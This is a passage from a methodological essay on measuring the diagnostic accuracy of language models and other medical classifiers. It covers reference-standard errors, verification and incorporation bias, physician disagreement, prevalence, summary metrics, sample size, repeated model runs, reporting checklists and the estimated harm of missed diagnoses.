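Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for programs that read medical images. Experts can't label images by the hundred thousand, so researchers increasingly have a language model extract the labels from radiologists' written reports. The simulation used 10,000 artificial cases and varied the labeler's sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%. When 10% of patients were ill, a labeler with a specificity of 90% reduced a perfect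 model's measured sensitivity to about 53%, while measured specificity stayed above 98% throughout. When 90% were ill, a labeler with a sensitivity of 90% reduced measured specificity to about 53%. (The abstract attributes the 53% sensitivity to a labeler with 95% specificity, but the results section gives 90%, and so does the formula. At 95% the formula gives 69%.)

Researchers who know the reference standard's error rates can correct for them with the same formula that corrects for a judge model's errors. In the example, the formula subtracts 2% of the group from the number of patients the standard labeled ill, then divides by SeR + SpR − 1, which is 0.98. For all 10,000 patients, it gives (298 − 200) / 0.98 = 100 who are ill. For the 100 whom the model labeled positive, it gives (100 − 2) / 0.98 = 100. Dividing the second result by the first recovers the model's true sensitivity of 100%.

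The corrected sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on the error rates assumed for the reference standard. Sherwin works through a study of 110 patients with a measured sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If those rates are instead 75% and 90%, the corrected sensitivity is 85% and the corrected specificity is 100%, capped from the 101.5% the formula gives. A result above 100% is a sign that the assumed rates don't fit the counts.

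When nobody knows the error rates, statisticians can treat the patient's true state as an unobserved variable and estimate it from several imperfect tests, but this also requires assumptions. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives an example with three test results per patient. These can combine in only eight ways, too few to estimate every error rate and correlation, so the analysis relies on several assumptions, including that recorded cancer diagnoses are never false positives.

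### Errors that the model and the standard share

These formulas assume that the model and the standard make their mistakes independently. When they do, an imperfect standard usually makes the model look worse than it is, according to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023). If both tend to be wrong about the same patients, the model can look better than it is. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high overall because the standard shared many of its errors.

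*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference standard finds only half of the ill patients but never marks a healthy person as ill, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the measured sensitivity is also 80%. If their results among the ill have a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the new test finds 96% of the patients the standard found. It finds only 64% of the patients the standard missed, but the study counts those patients as healthy, so they are left out of the measured sensitivity.

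The model and the experts are likely to make the same errors whenever they work from the same material. In 33 of the 44 dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, the standard was a human reading of the same image the program had analyzed. One family of commercial programs had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with two readers of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when compared with three-dimensional scans in another study. The two studies also differed in their patients and design, so the standard may not explain the whole gap.

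An error in a patient's chart can mislead both a language model and the doctor who reviews the chart to check the model's diagnosis. If a nurse wrote down a normal blood pressure when it was low, both may conclude that the patient did not have sepsis. The study then records a true negative, even if the patient had sepsis.

### When only flagged patients get the definitive test

Biopsies and invasive scans carry risks, so doctors order them mostly for patients who already have a worrying result. Verification bias arises when a study counts only the patients who had the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical people who have a scan for cancer:

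| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer on biopsy | Estimated cancers among all people in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 / 60, or 58%. But 360 of the people with normal scans never had a biopsy, and some of them probably have cancer.

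The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, applies the cancer rate among biopsied people to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One eighth of the biopsied people with normal scans had it, which suggests 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%, so the scan misses more than 40% of cancers, though it had seemed to find nearly all of them. The corrected specificity is 350 / 383, or 91%.

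This correction assumes that the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the sickest-looking people with normal scans for biopsy, one eighth is too high a rate for those who weren't biopsied, and the corrected sensitivity is too low. One or two cases can also change the estimate a lot when there are few known misses. With two cancers among the 40 biopsied people instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no misses among verified patients. A single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%.

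If a hospital used a language model to decide who gets a scan for a blood clot, and nobody else had the scan, the model would have no recorded misses, and its measured sensitivity would be 100% however many clots it overlooked. Scanning a random sample of the patients it labelled negative would solve the problem, provided the sample was large enough to contain more than a handful of misses. Researchers could also follow up every patient, but studies often don't. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, of which only seven had checked a cancer registry for the women who screened negative.

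Relying on follow-up for unflagged patients gives them a different reference standard from flagged patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an X-ray of the lung's arteries, the definitive test. The other 74 counted as free of clots if none became apparent during follow-up. A small clot that dissolved unnoticed would count as a true negative, which raises measured sensitivity, and a new clot that formed after the scan would count as a miss.

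### When the model's answer helps decide the truth

Incorporation bias occurs when the result of the test under study forms part of the reference standard. Suppose a hospital shows its doctors the model's answer, and researchers later use the doctors' discharge diagnoses to evaluate the model. Doctors who were unsure may have adopted the model's suggestion.

Take the 1,000 emergency patients from the earlier example, 100 of whom have sepsis, and assume that the doctors would have been right about every one of them without the model. Now suppose that whenever the model's answer contradicts their own, they adopt it half the time. Five of the ten misses become true negatives, and 45 of the 90 false alarms become true positives:

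| | Independent diagnosis | Diagnosis influenced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 135 |
| False negatives | 10 | 5 |
| False positives | 90 | 45 |
| True negatives | 810 | 815 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 75% |

Every measure improves because the doctors got worse. The hospital also appears to have had 140 patients with sepsis instead of 100.

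No standard formula reverses this bias, because the table does not show how often the doctors changed their minds. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review that encountered the same bias in traditional Chinese medicine, concludes that no adjustment in a meta-analysis can restore the missing independence. The usual remedy is to have people who haven't seen the model's output make the diagnosis. But Alkhattab and Bokhary note that this does not remove errors caused by the model and those people looking at the same image.

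Information can also leak from a case report into the system being tested. Ahmed and colleagues describe systems that consult a medical database when they diagnose published cases. If the database already contains facts from the case report, the system may find the right answer without being able to diagnose a new patient.

### When the experts disagree

For many questions, the best available standard is a panel of doctors. For AcuityBench, five emergency physicians from a pool of 20 rated each of 667 cases. The researchers set aside 217 as ambiguous. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.041 for the ambiguous cases and 0.863 for the other 450.

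Much of that contrast comes from the method, because the researchers sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed. The figure for all 667 cases, 0.545, is a better measure of their agreement. The sorting rule squares the distance between two ratings, so it allows a three-to-two split between neighboring levels of urgency but does not allow one physician to be two levels away from the other four. In 70 of the ambiguous cases, at least one physician would have told the patient to stay at home and another would have sent the patient to the emergency department.

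Researchers have four main ways to count such cases. Suppose that three of five physicians think a patient needs emergency care now and two do not:

| Approach | Model's label is "emergency" | Model's label is "not an emergency" |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the case | Not counted | Not counted |
| Take the majority | 1 true positive | 1 false negative |
| Accept either answer | Correct | Correct |
| Score against the spread | 0.6 true positive, 0.4 false positive | 0.6 false negative, 0.4 true negative |

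Excluding disputed cases leaves labels that few physicians would contest, which suits a comparison between models. But it also removes many of the difficult patients. In AcuityBench, disputed cases were a third of those the physicians rated. The resulting error rates apply only to clear cases, although a model in use also has to answer patients whose cases are unclear.

Taking the majority vote keeps every patient but treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. It also forces a yes or no from doctors who may have been unsure, which can bias the measured accuracy. A simulation in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018* set out to demonstrate this bias. AcuityBench uses the median rating, which is similar to the majority. If the researchers had kept the 217 ambiguous cases and used their medians, 24 would have counted as emergencies,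 and another 32 would have fallen on the border between an emergency and a visit within 48 hours.

Accepting a range of answers can only reduce the number of errors, which is reasonable if both answers are good medicine. However, a model that always chose the less urgent of two acceptable answers would get the same perfect score as one that always chose the more urgent, so the study would not detect either tendency.

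Scoring against the spread of physicians' opinions preserves the most information, but when physicians disagree, any single answer counts as partly wrong. In a variant of this method, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the distribution of a model's repeated answers with that of the physicians' ratings. The models' answers varied much less. The pooled answers of three leading models had a majority for one level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. Still, a spread of opinions is not a probability of disease. If three of five physicians recommend the emergency department, the patient doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being seriously ill.

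The choice can change which kind of error a model seems to make. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used an image classifier, not a language model, that labeled 50 knee X-rays as showing arthritis or not. A radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the images without seeing the classifier's labels or the originals, and assigned 23 of them to a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. The counts in the study give four different results for the same 50 answers:

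| Reference standard | False negatives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels from the public collection | 8 | 7 | 68% | 72% |
| Panel, doubtful images excluded | 6 | 0 | 71% | 100% |
| Panel, doubtful images count as healthy | 6 | 9 | 71% | 69% |
| Panel, doubtful images count as arthritic | 20 | 0 | 55% | 100% |

The classifier has either no false alarms or more false alarms than misses, depending on how the doubtful images are handled. The panel is not clearly a better guide than the original labels, because its members agreed only slightly on the exact grade before discussing the images (a kappa of 0.181, on a scale similar to alpha's).

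### When the model is right and the panel is wrong

If a panel is wrong about a patient and the model is right, the study records an error by the model. Suppose half of the patients are ill and the panel is right about 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. A perfect model will have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 90%. A model that always gives the panel's diagnosis, including its mistakes, will score 100% on both, so the worse model will rank higher. A study can't show that a model is more accurate than the panel if it counts the panel's diagnoses as the truth.

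AcuityBench had another emergency physician review 20 cases on which its panel had been as divided as possible. This physician saw the panel's ratings and agreed with its median in six cases and with GPT-5.4's label in ten. One patient had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. The panel's median rating and GPT-5.4's label were both home monitoring, but the reviewer chose the emergency department. A model that recommended emergency care would have a false positive by the panel's label and a true positive by the reviewer's. The review shows that the median is a weak standard for such cases, but one person's opinion of 20 deliberately chosen cases does not show that GPT-5.4 is more accurate than the panel.

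More opinions may not settle the matter, because some disagreements are not about the facts. The reviewer also scored how well GPT-5.4 had identified the question on which each case turned, and gave it at least four out of five every time, including in the ten cases where the reviewer and the model chose different levels of urgency. They apparently identified the same danger but differed on how much risk justifies a trip to the hospital. A brain scan can show whether the patient with the head injury was bleeding inside the skull, but whether a small chance of bleeding warrants the scan depends on how one weighs a missed emergency against a wasted visit.

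When a patient's true diagnosis can be established, researchers can look for evidence that neither the model nor the panel had, such as a later scan. Checking only the cases on which the two disagree, which are the model's apparent errors, can raise the model's measured accuracy but not lower it. An error is removed whenever the new evidence supports the model's diagnosis, while mistakes that the model and panel share still count as correct. To find those shared mistakes, researchers also have to recheck a random sample of the cases on which the model and panel agree.

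## Prevalence, case selection and sample size

Even with a correct label for every answer and a correct diagnosis for every patient, the number of errors depends on who the patients are. Suppose that a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% assesses 10,000 patients in each of four places where the target condition is more or less common:

| Prevalence | Patients who are ill | False negatives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
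|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 999 | 0.9% | 99.99% |

The model makes 1,000 errors in every row, so its accuracy is always 90%, but the ratio of false alarms to misses changes. When half of the patients are ill, misses and false alarms are equally common. At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 false alarms for every miss. According to *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, prevalence determines how many ill patients any test misses and how many healthy people get unnecessary treatment, whatever the test's sensitivity and specificity.

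### From prevalence to predictive value

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value at any prevalence. Let p, Se and Sp again stand for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The probability that a randomly chosen patient is ill and gets a positive label is p × Se. The probability that the patient is healthy and gets a positive label is (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The positive predictive value is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

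positive predictive value = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

At a prevalence of 1%, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%.

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds of disease after a positive label are the odds before the test multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp). For this model the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If one patient in 100 is ill, the odds are 1 to 99 before the test, and a positive label raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so one positive label in 12 is correct.

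When a disease is rare, a small change in specificity can matter more than a larger one in sensitivity. *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025), a review of COVID-19 tests, reports an average sensitivity of 53.0% and specificity of 99.6% in people without symptoms where testing was open to anyone. Among those with a suspected exposure, the figures were 58.6% and 99.4%. If 0.5% of the people tested in each group are infected, the positive predictive values are 40% and 33%. Per 10,000 people tested, the lower specificity raises the number of false positives from about 40 to about 60, while the higher sensitivity adds only about three true positives.

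Test sets for language models can contain a far higher proportion of emergencies than the cases a model would be used for in practice. Of the 527 clear cases in AcuityBench, 262 were emergencies. On a set like that, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a positive predictive value of about 90%. If the same model answered health questions from the public, and 2% of the people asking needed emergency care, its positive predictive value would be about 16%.

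When a test set has an artificial share of emergencies, readers can replace its predictive values with ones calculated from its sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, which they often do not.

### Textbook cases and ambiguous ones

A test's sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients who have it, and its specificity depends on how closely the healthy patients resemble them. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases lie on a continuum, and that tests are most often wrong about people close to the line between having the disease and not having it. For example, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or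 accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

They also work through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first study implies a positive predictive value of 78% and the second 50%. Among 10,000 of these patients, the doctor would expect 30 misses and 270 false alarms based on the first study, but 280 and 720 based on the second.

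The dipstick test for urinary tract infections is a documented example. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) covers 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the dipstick test, doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. The test's sensitivity was 92% (95% confidence interval 82% to 98%) in the 107 patients whose estimated probability was above 50%, who had many typical symptoms. In the other 259 it was 56% (3% to 79%). The second figure is very uncertain, but its interval lies entirely below the first group's.

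Case mix often changes with prevalence. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test developed on hospital patients typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in general practice. The effect is common but not universal. They cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

The amount of detail in a case also affects how accurately language models diagnose. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 160 patients with low back pain at a Beijing hospital. Each model first received only the patient's main complaint, then a 33-item questionnaire covering symptoms, medical history and a physical examination. Among the 120 patients with a musculoskeletal disorder, ChatGPT 5.1 named the right diagnosis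 for 35.0% from the complaint alone and 87.5% with the questionnaire. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 48.3% to 76.7%, so the questionnaire reversed which model was more accurate. The patients were the same both times, so these changes reflect the added information and not case mix. Case selection can create a similar difference, however, because a vignette that lists every relevant finding gives a model more information than a patient's first message to a chatbot.

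The case mix in that study was also artificial. Ma and colleagues selected 20 patients for each of eight diagnoses, so 60 of the 160 had cancer or a spinal infection. They included only patients for whom further tests or a hospital stay had led to a definite diagnosis, and none of the eight diagnoses was ordinary backache that clears up by itself. The study therefore cannot show how often the models would raise false alarms about patients with ordinary backache, who make up much of a family doctor's back pain practice.

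Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar gap between the early and late stages of a case. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, step by step on 29 vignettes. The models failed most often at the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and least often at the final diagnosis. The scoring probably exaggerates the difference, because an answer failed unless it contained every correct option and no incorrect one, and this standard is harder to meet with a list of diseases than with a single diagnosis. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

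Many studies still test models on textbook cases. In Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues' review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026), 21 of 31 studies used vignettes or other made-up cases, and 24 had a high risk of bias from how researchers selected patients. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a framework for testing such programs, reports that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations. A model's sensitivity for typical heart attacks, for example, may not carry over to heart attacks without chest pain.

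### Five summary scores on the same patients

Researchers often reduce the confusion matrix to one number. The table compares five such scores for the model with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and for a program that labels everyone healthy:

| Score | Formula | Model, 50% ill | Model, 1% ill | Always "healthy", 1% ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
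| Balanced accuracy | (Se + Sp) / 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Youden's index | Se + Sp − 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0 (by convention) |

Accuracy ranks the useless program first because 99% of the patients are healthy. Balanced accuracy and Youden's index correct this by giving the ill and the healthy equal weight. They contain the same information, since Youden's index is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Neither changes with prevalence, so both are suitable for comparing models across studies with a similar case mix. However, a reader could not tell from a balanced accuracy of 0.90 that 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

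F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it falls sharply when false alarms outnumber correct ones. It ignores true negatives, and its value depends on which outcome the researchers call positive. If they called "healthy" the positive outcome, the model's F1 at 1% disease prevalence would be 0.95 and the useless program's would be 0.995.

The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the model's labels and the truth. It uses all four cells and stays the same if the researchers swap positive and negative. But it drops from 0.80 to 0.26 between the two settings for the same model, so coefficients from studies with different prevalences are not comparable.

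All five scores can also hide which error a model tends to make. Take two more models at a prevalence of 1%, again with 10,000 patients. Model A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, so it misses 5 ill patients and raises 1,485 false alarms. Model B has the two rates reversed, so it misses 15 and raises 495. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a Youden's index of 0.80. B scores higher on F1 (0.25 against 0.11) and the Matthews coefficient (0.34 against 0.22), although it misses three times as many ill patients. B is the better choice only if avoiding 990 false alarms justifies missing ten more ill patients. Making that judgment explicit requires a different measure, such as expected cost or net benefit.

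### When few of the patients are ill

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of ill patients, however many healthy ones the study includes. Each row below shows a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

| Ill patients detected | 95% interval for sensitivity | Patients needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
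| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 1,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 10,000 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 100,000 |

The back pain study had only 20 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. ChatGPT recognized the cancer in 55% of them without the questionnaire and 60% with it, a difference of one patient. The confidence interval for the 60% is 39% to 78%, so the study can show that the model misses many of these cancers, but not whether the questionnaire helped.

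Rare diagnoses cause the same difficulty even in a larger study. *Etiologic classification of suspected MINOCA using cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports* tested a language model on heart scan reports. Sensitivity was 85% to 86% for the common diagnoses but 44.4% for takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle. Specificity for takotsubo syndrome was 100%. The positive predictive value could not be calculated for some rare diagnoses, which happens when a model never gives that diagnosis and the denominator is zero.

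A model that misses no ill patients in a study may still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses among n ill patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with no misses is the one that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With 30 ill patients and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. To show that it is below 1%, a study needs about 300 ill patients and no misses, which means 15,000 patients at a prevalence of 2%. One miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 475 ill patients with only one miss.

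A reported sensitivity of 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients had the condition. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a study in which Llama 3 70B found every surgical site infection, with a specificity of 86%. The miss rate is probably below 1% if there were 300 infections, but it could be 26% if there were only ten. (The rule of three gives 30% for ten infections because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

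These numbers are a good reason to enrich a test set with ill patients, since finding 300 past emergencies in a hospital's records is much easier than waiting for 15,000 new patients. The researchers should include every emergency from a given period, with the notes as they stood when the patient arrived. If they pick only clear examples, the result won't apply to less obvious ones. They also need enough healthy patients to measure specificity well, because a specificity of 98% means twice as many false alarms as one of 99%.

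### Repeated runs are not new patients

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word partly at random. Researchers can easily run a case many times, and the total number of answers may then look like a large sample. Rao and colleagues collected 16,254 responses by asking each of 21 models 258 questions three times, but all the questions came from 29 vignettes. More runs give a better estimate of how the models handle those 29 patients but add little information about how they would handle others.

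Suppose a study gives a model 30 emergency cases, ten times each, and the model never misses one. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its miss rate for new patients is about 10%, because the study has only 30 patients. Applying the rule to all 300 answers would give a limit of 1%, which is too low.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. For n cases with k runs each, it is

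effective sample size = (n × k) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same case. If r is 0.8, ten runs of 30 cases are worth about 37 independent patients. No number of further runs could raise this above 37.5.

Answers to several questions about the same case may not be independent. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, asked three models five multiple-choice questions on each of 100 textbook cases. To compare the models, they scored each case from 0 to 5 and treated the case, not the question, as the unit of analysis. But their intervals for overall accuracy, such as ChatGPT-5.2's 480 correct answers out of 500, treat all the answers as independent and are therefore likely to be too narrow. They ran each case once per model, so, as they acknowledge, the study could not measure how much the answers vary between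 runs.

The consistency of models' answers across repeats varies widely between studies. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that help specialists plan cancer treatment, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were.

When the answers do vary, the rule for combining them can change the sensitivity. Suppose a model always recognizes 80 of 100 emergencies and recognizes each of the other 20 in 60% of runs. The average sensitivity over all runs is 92%. If the researchers instead use each case's most frequent label across many runs, the sensitivity is 100%. If the model recognized those 20 in only 40% of runs, the average would be 88% and the majority rule would give 80%. Counting a case as positive if any run is positive would find nearly all the emergencies, but it would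 also increase false alarms. A healthy patient with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each run has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm over five runs.

The best rule for combining runs is the one that matches how people will use the model. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets one answer, so the average over runs is the right estimate of the risk. Each emergency then adds the fraction of runs that caught it to the true positives and the rest to the false negatives. Rao and colleagues averaged over three runs in this way. AcuityBench used the most frequent of five answers, which fits a product that does the same. With either rule, researchers can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of cases and keeping each case's runs together.

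### What a study has to print

For a reader to rebuild the confusion matrix and judge how far it applies elsewhere, a study has to give:

- the number of different patients with and without the target condition, and how the researchers selected them
- the four counts for each model and each target condition, with inconclusive answers in a separate row
- the number of runs per patient and the rule for combining them
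- ideally, a file with every answer to every case, so that others can apply a different rule

The STARD and STARD-AI checklists require the cross-table and also a measure of precision, such as a confidence interval, for each accuracy estimate.

The main checklist for medical studies of language models is less strict about the counts. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Researchers should report the prompts, the consistency of the outputs, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They should also explain how they turned outputs into classes and chose any thresholds, and discuss statistical uncertainty. But no item requires the cross-table. One item covers the number of participants with and without the outcome, but it applies only to studies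 that use patient data, so a study based on vignettes could leave the number out. Researchers have to report performance using metrics they specified in advance. If they specified only accuracy, they could complete the checklist without reporting how many errors were misses.

Compliance was poor in the largest of the recent reviews. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 56 stated how many times the researchers asked the model each question. Of the 51 that repeated questions, 42 explained how they combined the answers and 28 analyzed how well the answers agreed. The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. This is weak evidence of the guideline's effect, because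 many of the later studies were probably complete by then. Smaller reviews found similar gaps. In the tumor board review, 3 of 31 studies fully reported the model's settings, and *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies of kidney medicine often left out details of the data and prompts.

Suh and colleagues did not check whether studies reported the four counts, so their review cannot show how many did. Among reviews of image-reading programs, *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* reports that 18 of its 27 studies gave all four. In *Performance of Deep Learning in Classifying Age-Related Macular Degeneration From Images*, a review of programs that detect an eye disease, most studies did not, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the counts.

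## Why a missed diagnosis and a false alarm carry different costs

In the earlier comparison of two models at a prevalence of 1%, model A missed 5 ill patients and raised 1,485 false alarms, while model B missed 15 and raised 495. Which one is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The argument for giving misses and false alarms different weights has four steps:

1. The two errors lead to different actions.
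2. Those actions differ in expected harm.
3. An evaluation should rank systems by the harm they lead to.
4. An evaluation therefore has to weight the errors by their harm, and counting them equally is itself a choice of weights.

A wrong diagnostic label usually changes the patient's care. A patient with sepsis who gets a false negative may go home without antibiotics, while a healthy person who gets a false positive may spend a night in hospital on a drip. The label makes no difference when the doctor would do the same thing regardless, such as order a blood culture. How often clinicians catch a wrong label has to be measured separately.

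The third step holds only for evaluations that guide a decision about use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 performance measures and separate statistical ones from those that take the costs of errors into account. In their view, good statistical results can't justify using a model. A developer can ignore costs when checking only whether a new version separates ill patients from healthy ones better than the old one, but a hospital choosing between the two versions has to consider them. The step also requires that many small harms to different people can together outweigh one large harm. Someone who thinks that no number of needless scans could outweigh a single death would have to scan everyone, however rare the disease.

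If a miss and a false alarm each cost half a unit, the average cost per patient is half the share of wrong labels, so accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost. Ranking models by accuracy is therefore the same as ranking them by harm on the assumption that both errors are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, but at the third, which covers health, a measure of how well models rank patients by risk was more common.

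Balanced accuracy also implicitly weights the two errors. Each miss lowers it in proportion to 1 / (number of ill patients), and each false alarm in proportion to 1 / (number of healthy ones). At a prevalence of 1%, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, and at 50% it counts as much as one. Models A and B tied on this score because A's ten fewer misses were offset by 990 more false alarms, 99 for each miss avoided. Van Calster and colleagues object to such measures because the weight depends on how common the disease is, which has little to do with how harmful it is to miss.

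### The harm from missed diagnoses

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after doctors miss a disease or diagnose it late, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of the 795,000 die. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of Americans who get it in a year by the share of patients who suffer serious harm because of such an error. They then extrapolated to all diseases.

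How often a missed diagnosis leads to serious harm depends on the disease. By these estimates, doctors initially miss 17.5% of strokes, and 9.8% of all stroke patients suffer serious harm as a result, so more than half of missed strokes lead to serious harm. For vascular diseases outside the five that the team studied individually, about 12% of misses do.

In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) question the harm rates, which are all based on one average from five studies. In those studies, 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. Two of the studies relied on physicians recalling an error, and physicians probably recalled the ones that caused harm. Two others used records chosen for signs that something had gone wrong. The fifth used voluntary incident reports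 and probably understated the harm. Without a control group, it is also unclear how many of these patients would have died or become disabled even with a prompt diagnosis. Marang-van de Mheen et al. favor the team's more conservative calculation, which gives 549,000.

A smaller recent study also points to a lower rate. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) found errors in the care of 52 of 347 patients. Of those 52, 5 (about 10%) suffered major harm, 30 moderate harm, 8 minor harm and 9 none, though "major harm" may not match "death or permanent disability" exactly.

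Emergency physicians disputed a related estimate from a 2022 review for a US federal agency, also led by Newman-Toker, which put deaths from diagnostic error in emergency departments at 250,000 a year. According to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*, ten professional organizations objected to the review's sources, interpretation and accuracy. *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023), published in ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, points out that the review's main figures come from three studies with 1,758 patients in Spain, Switzerland and Canada. The death rate is based on a single death, and ACEP Now calculates that a proper confidence interval would run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The college represents the doctors under criticism, but one death is still too few for a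 national estimate. The figure of 795,000 does not depend on that death rate, although Newman-Toker and colleagues cite the review as support.

Even by the lower national estimate, missed diagnoses of dangerous diseases seriously harm about half a million people each year. But we can't tell from these studies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only false negatives and left out harm from unnecessary tests and treatment.

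### The harm from false alarms

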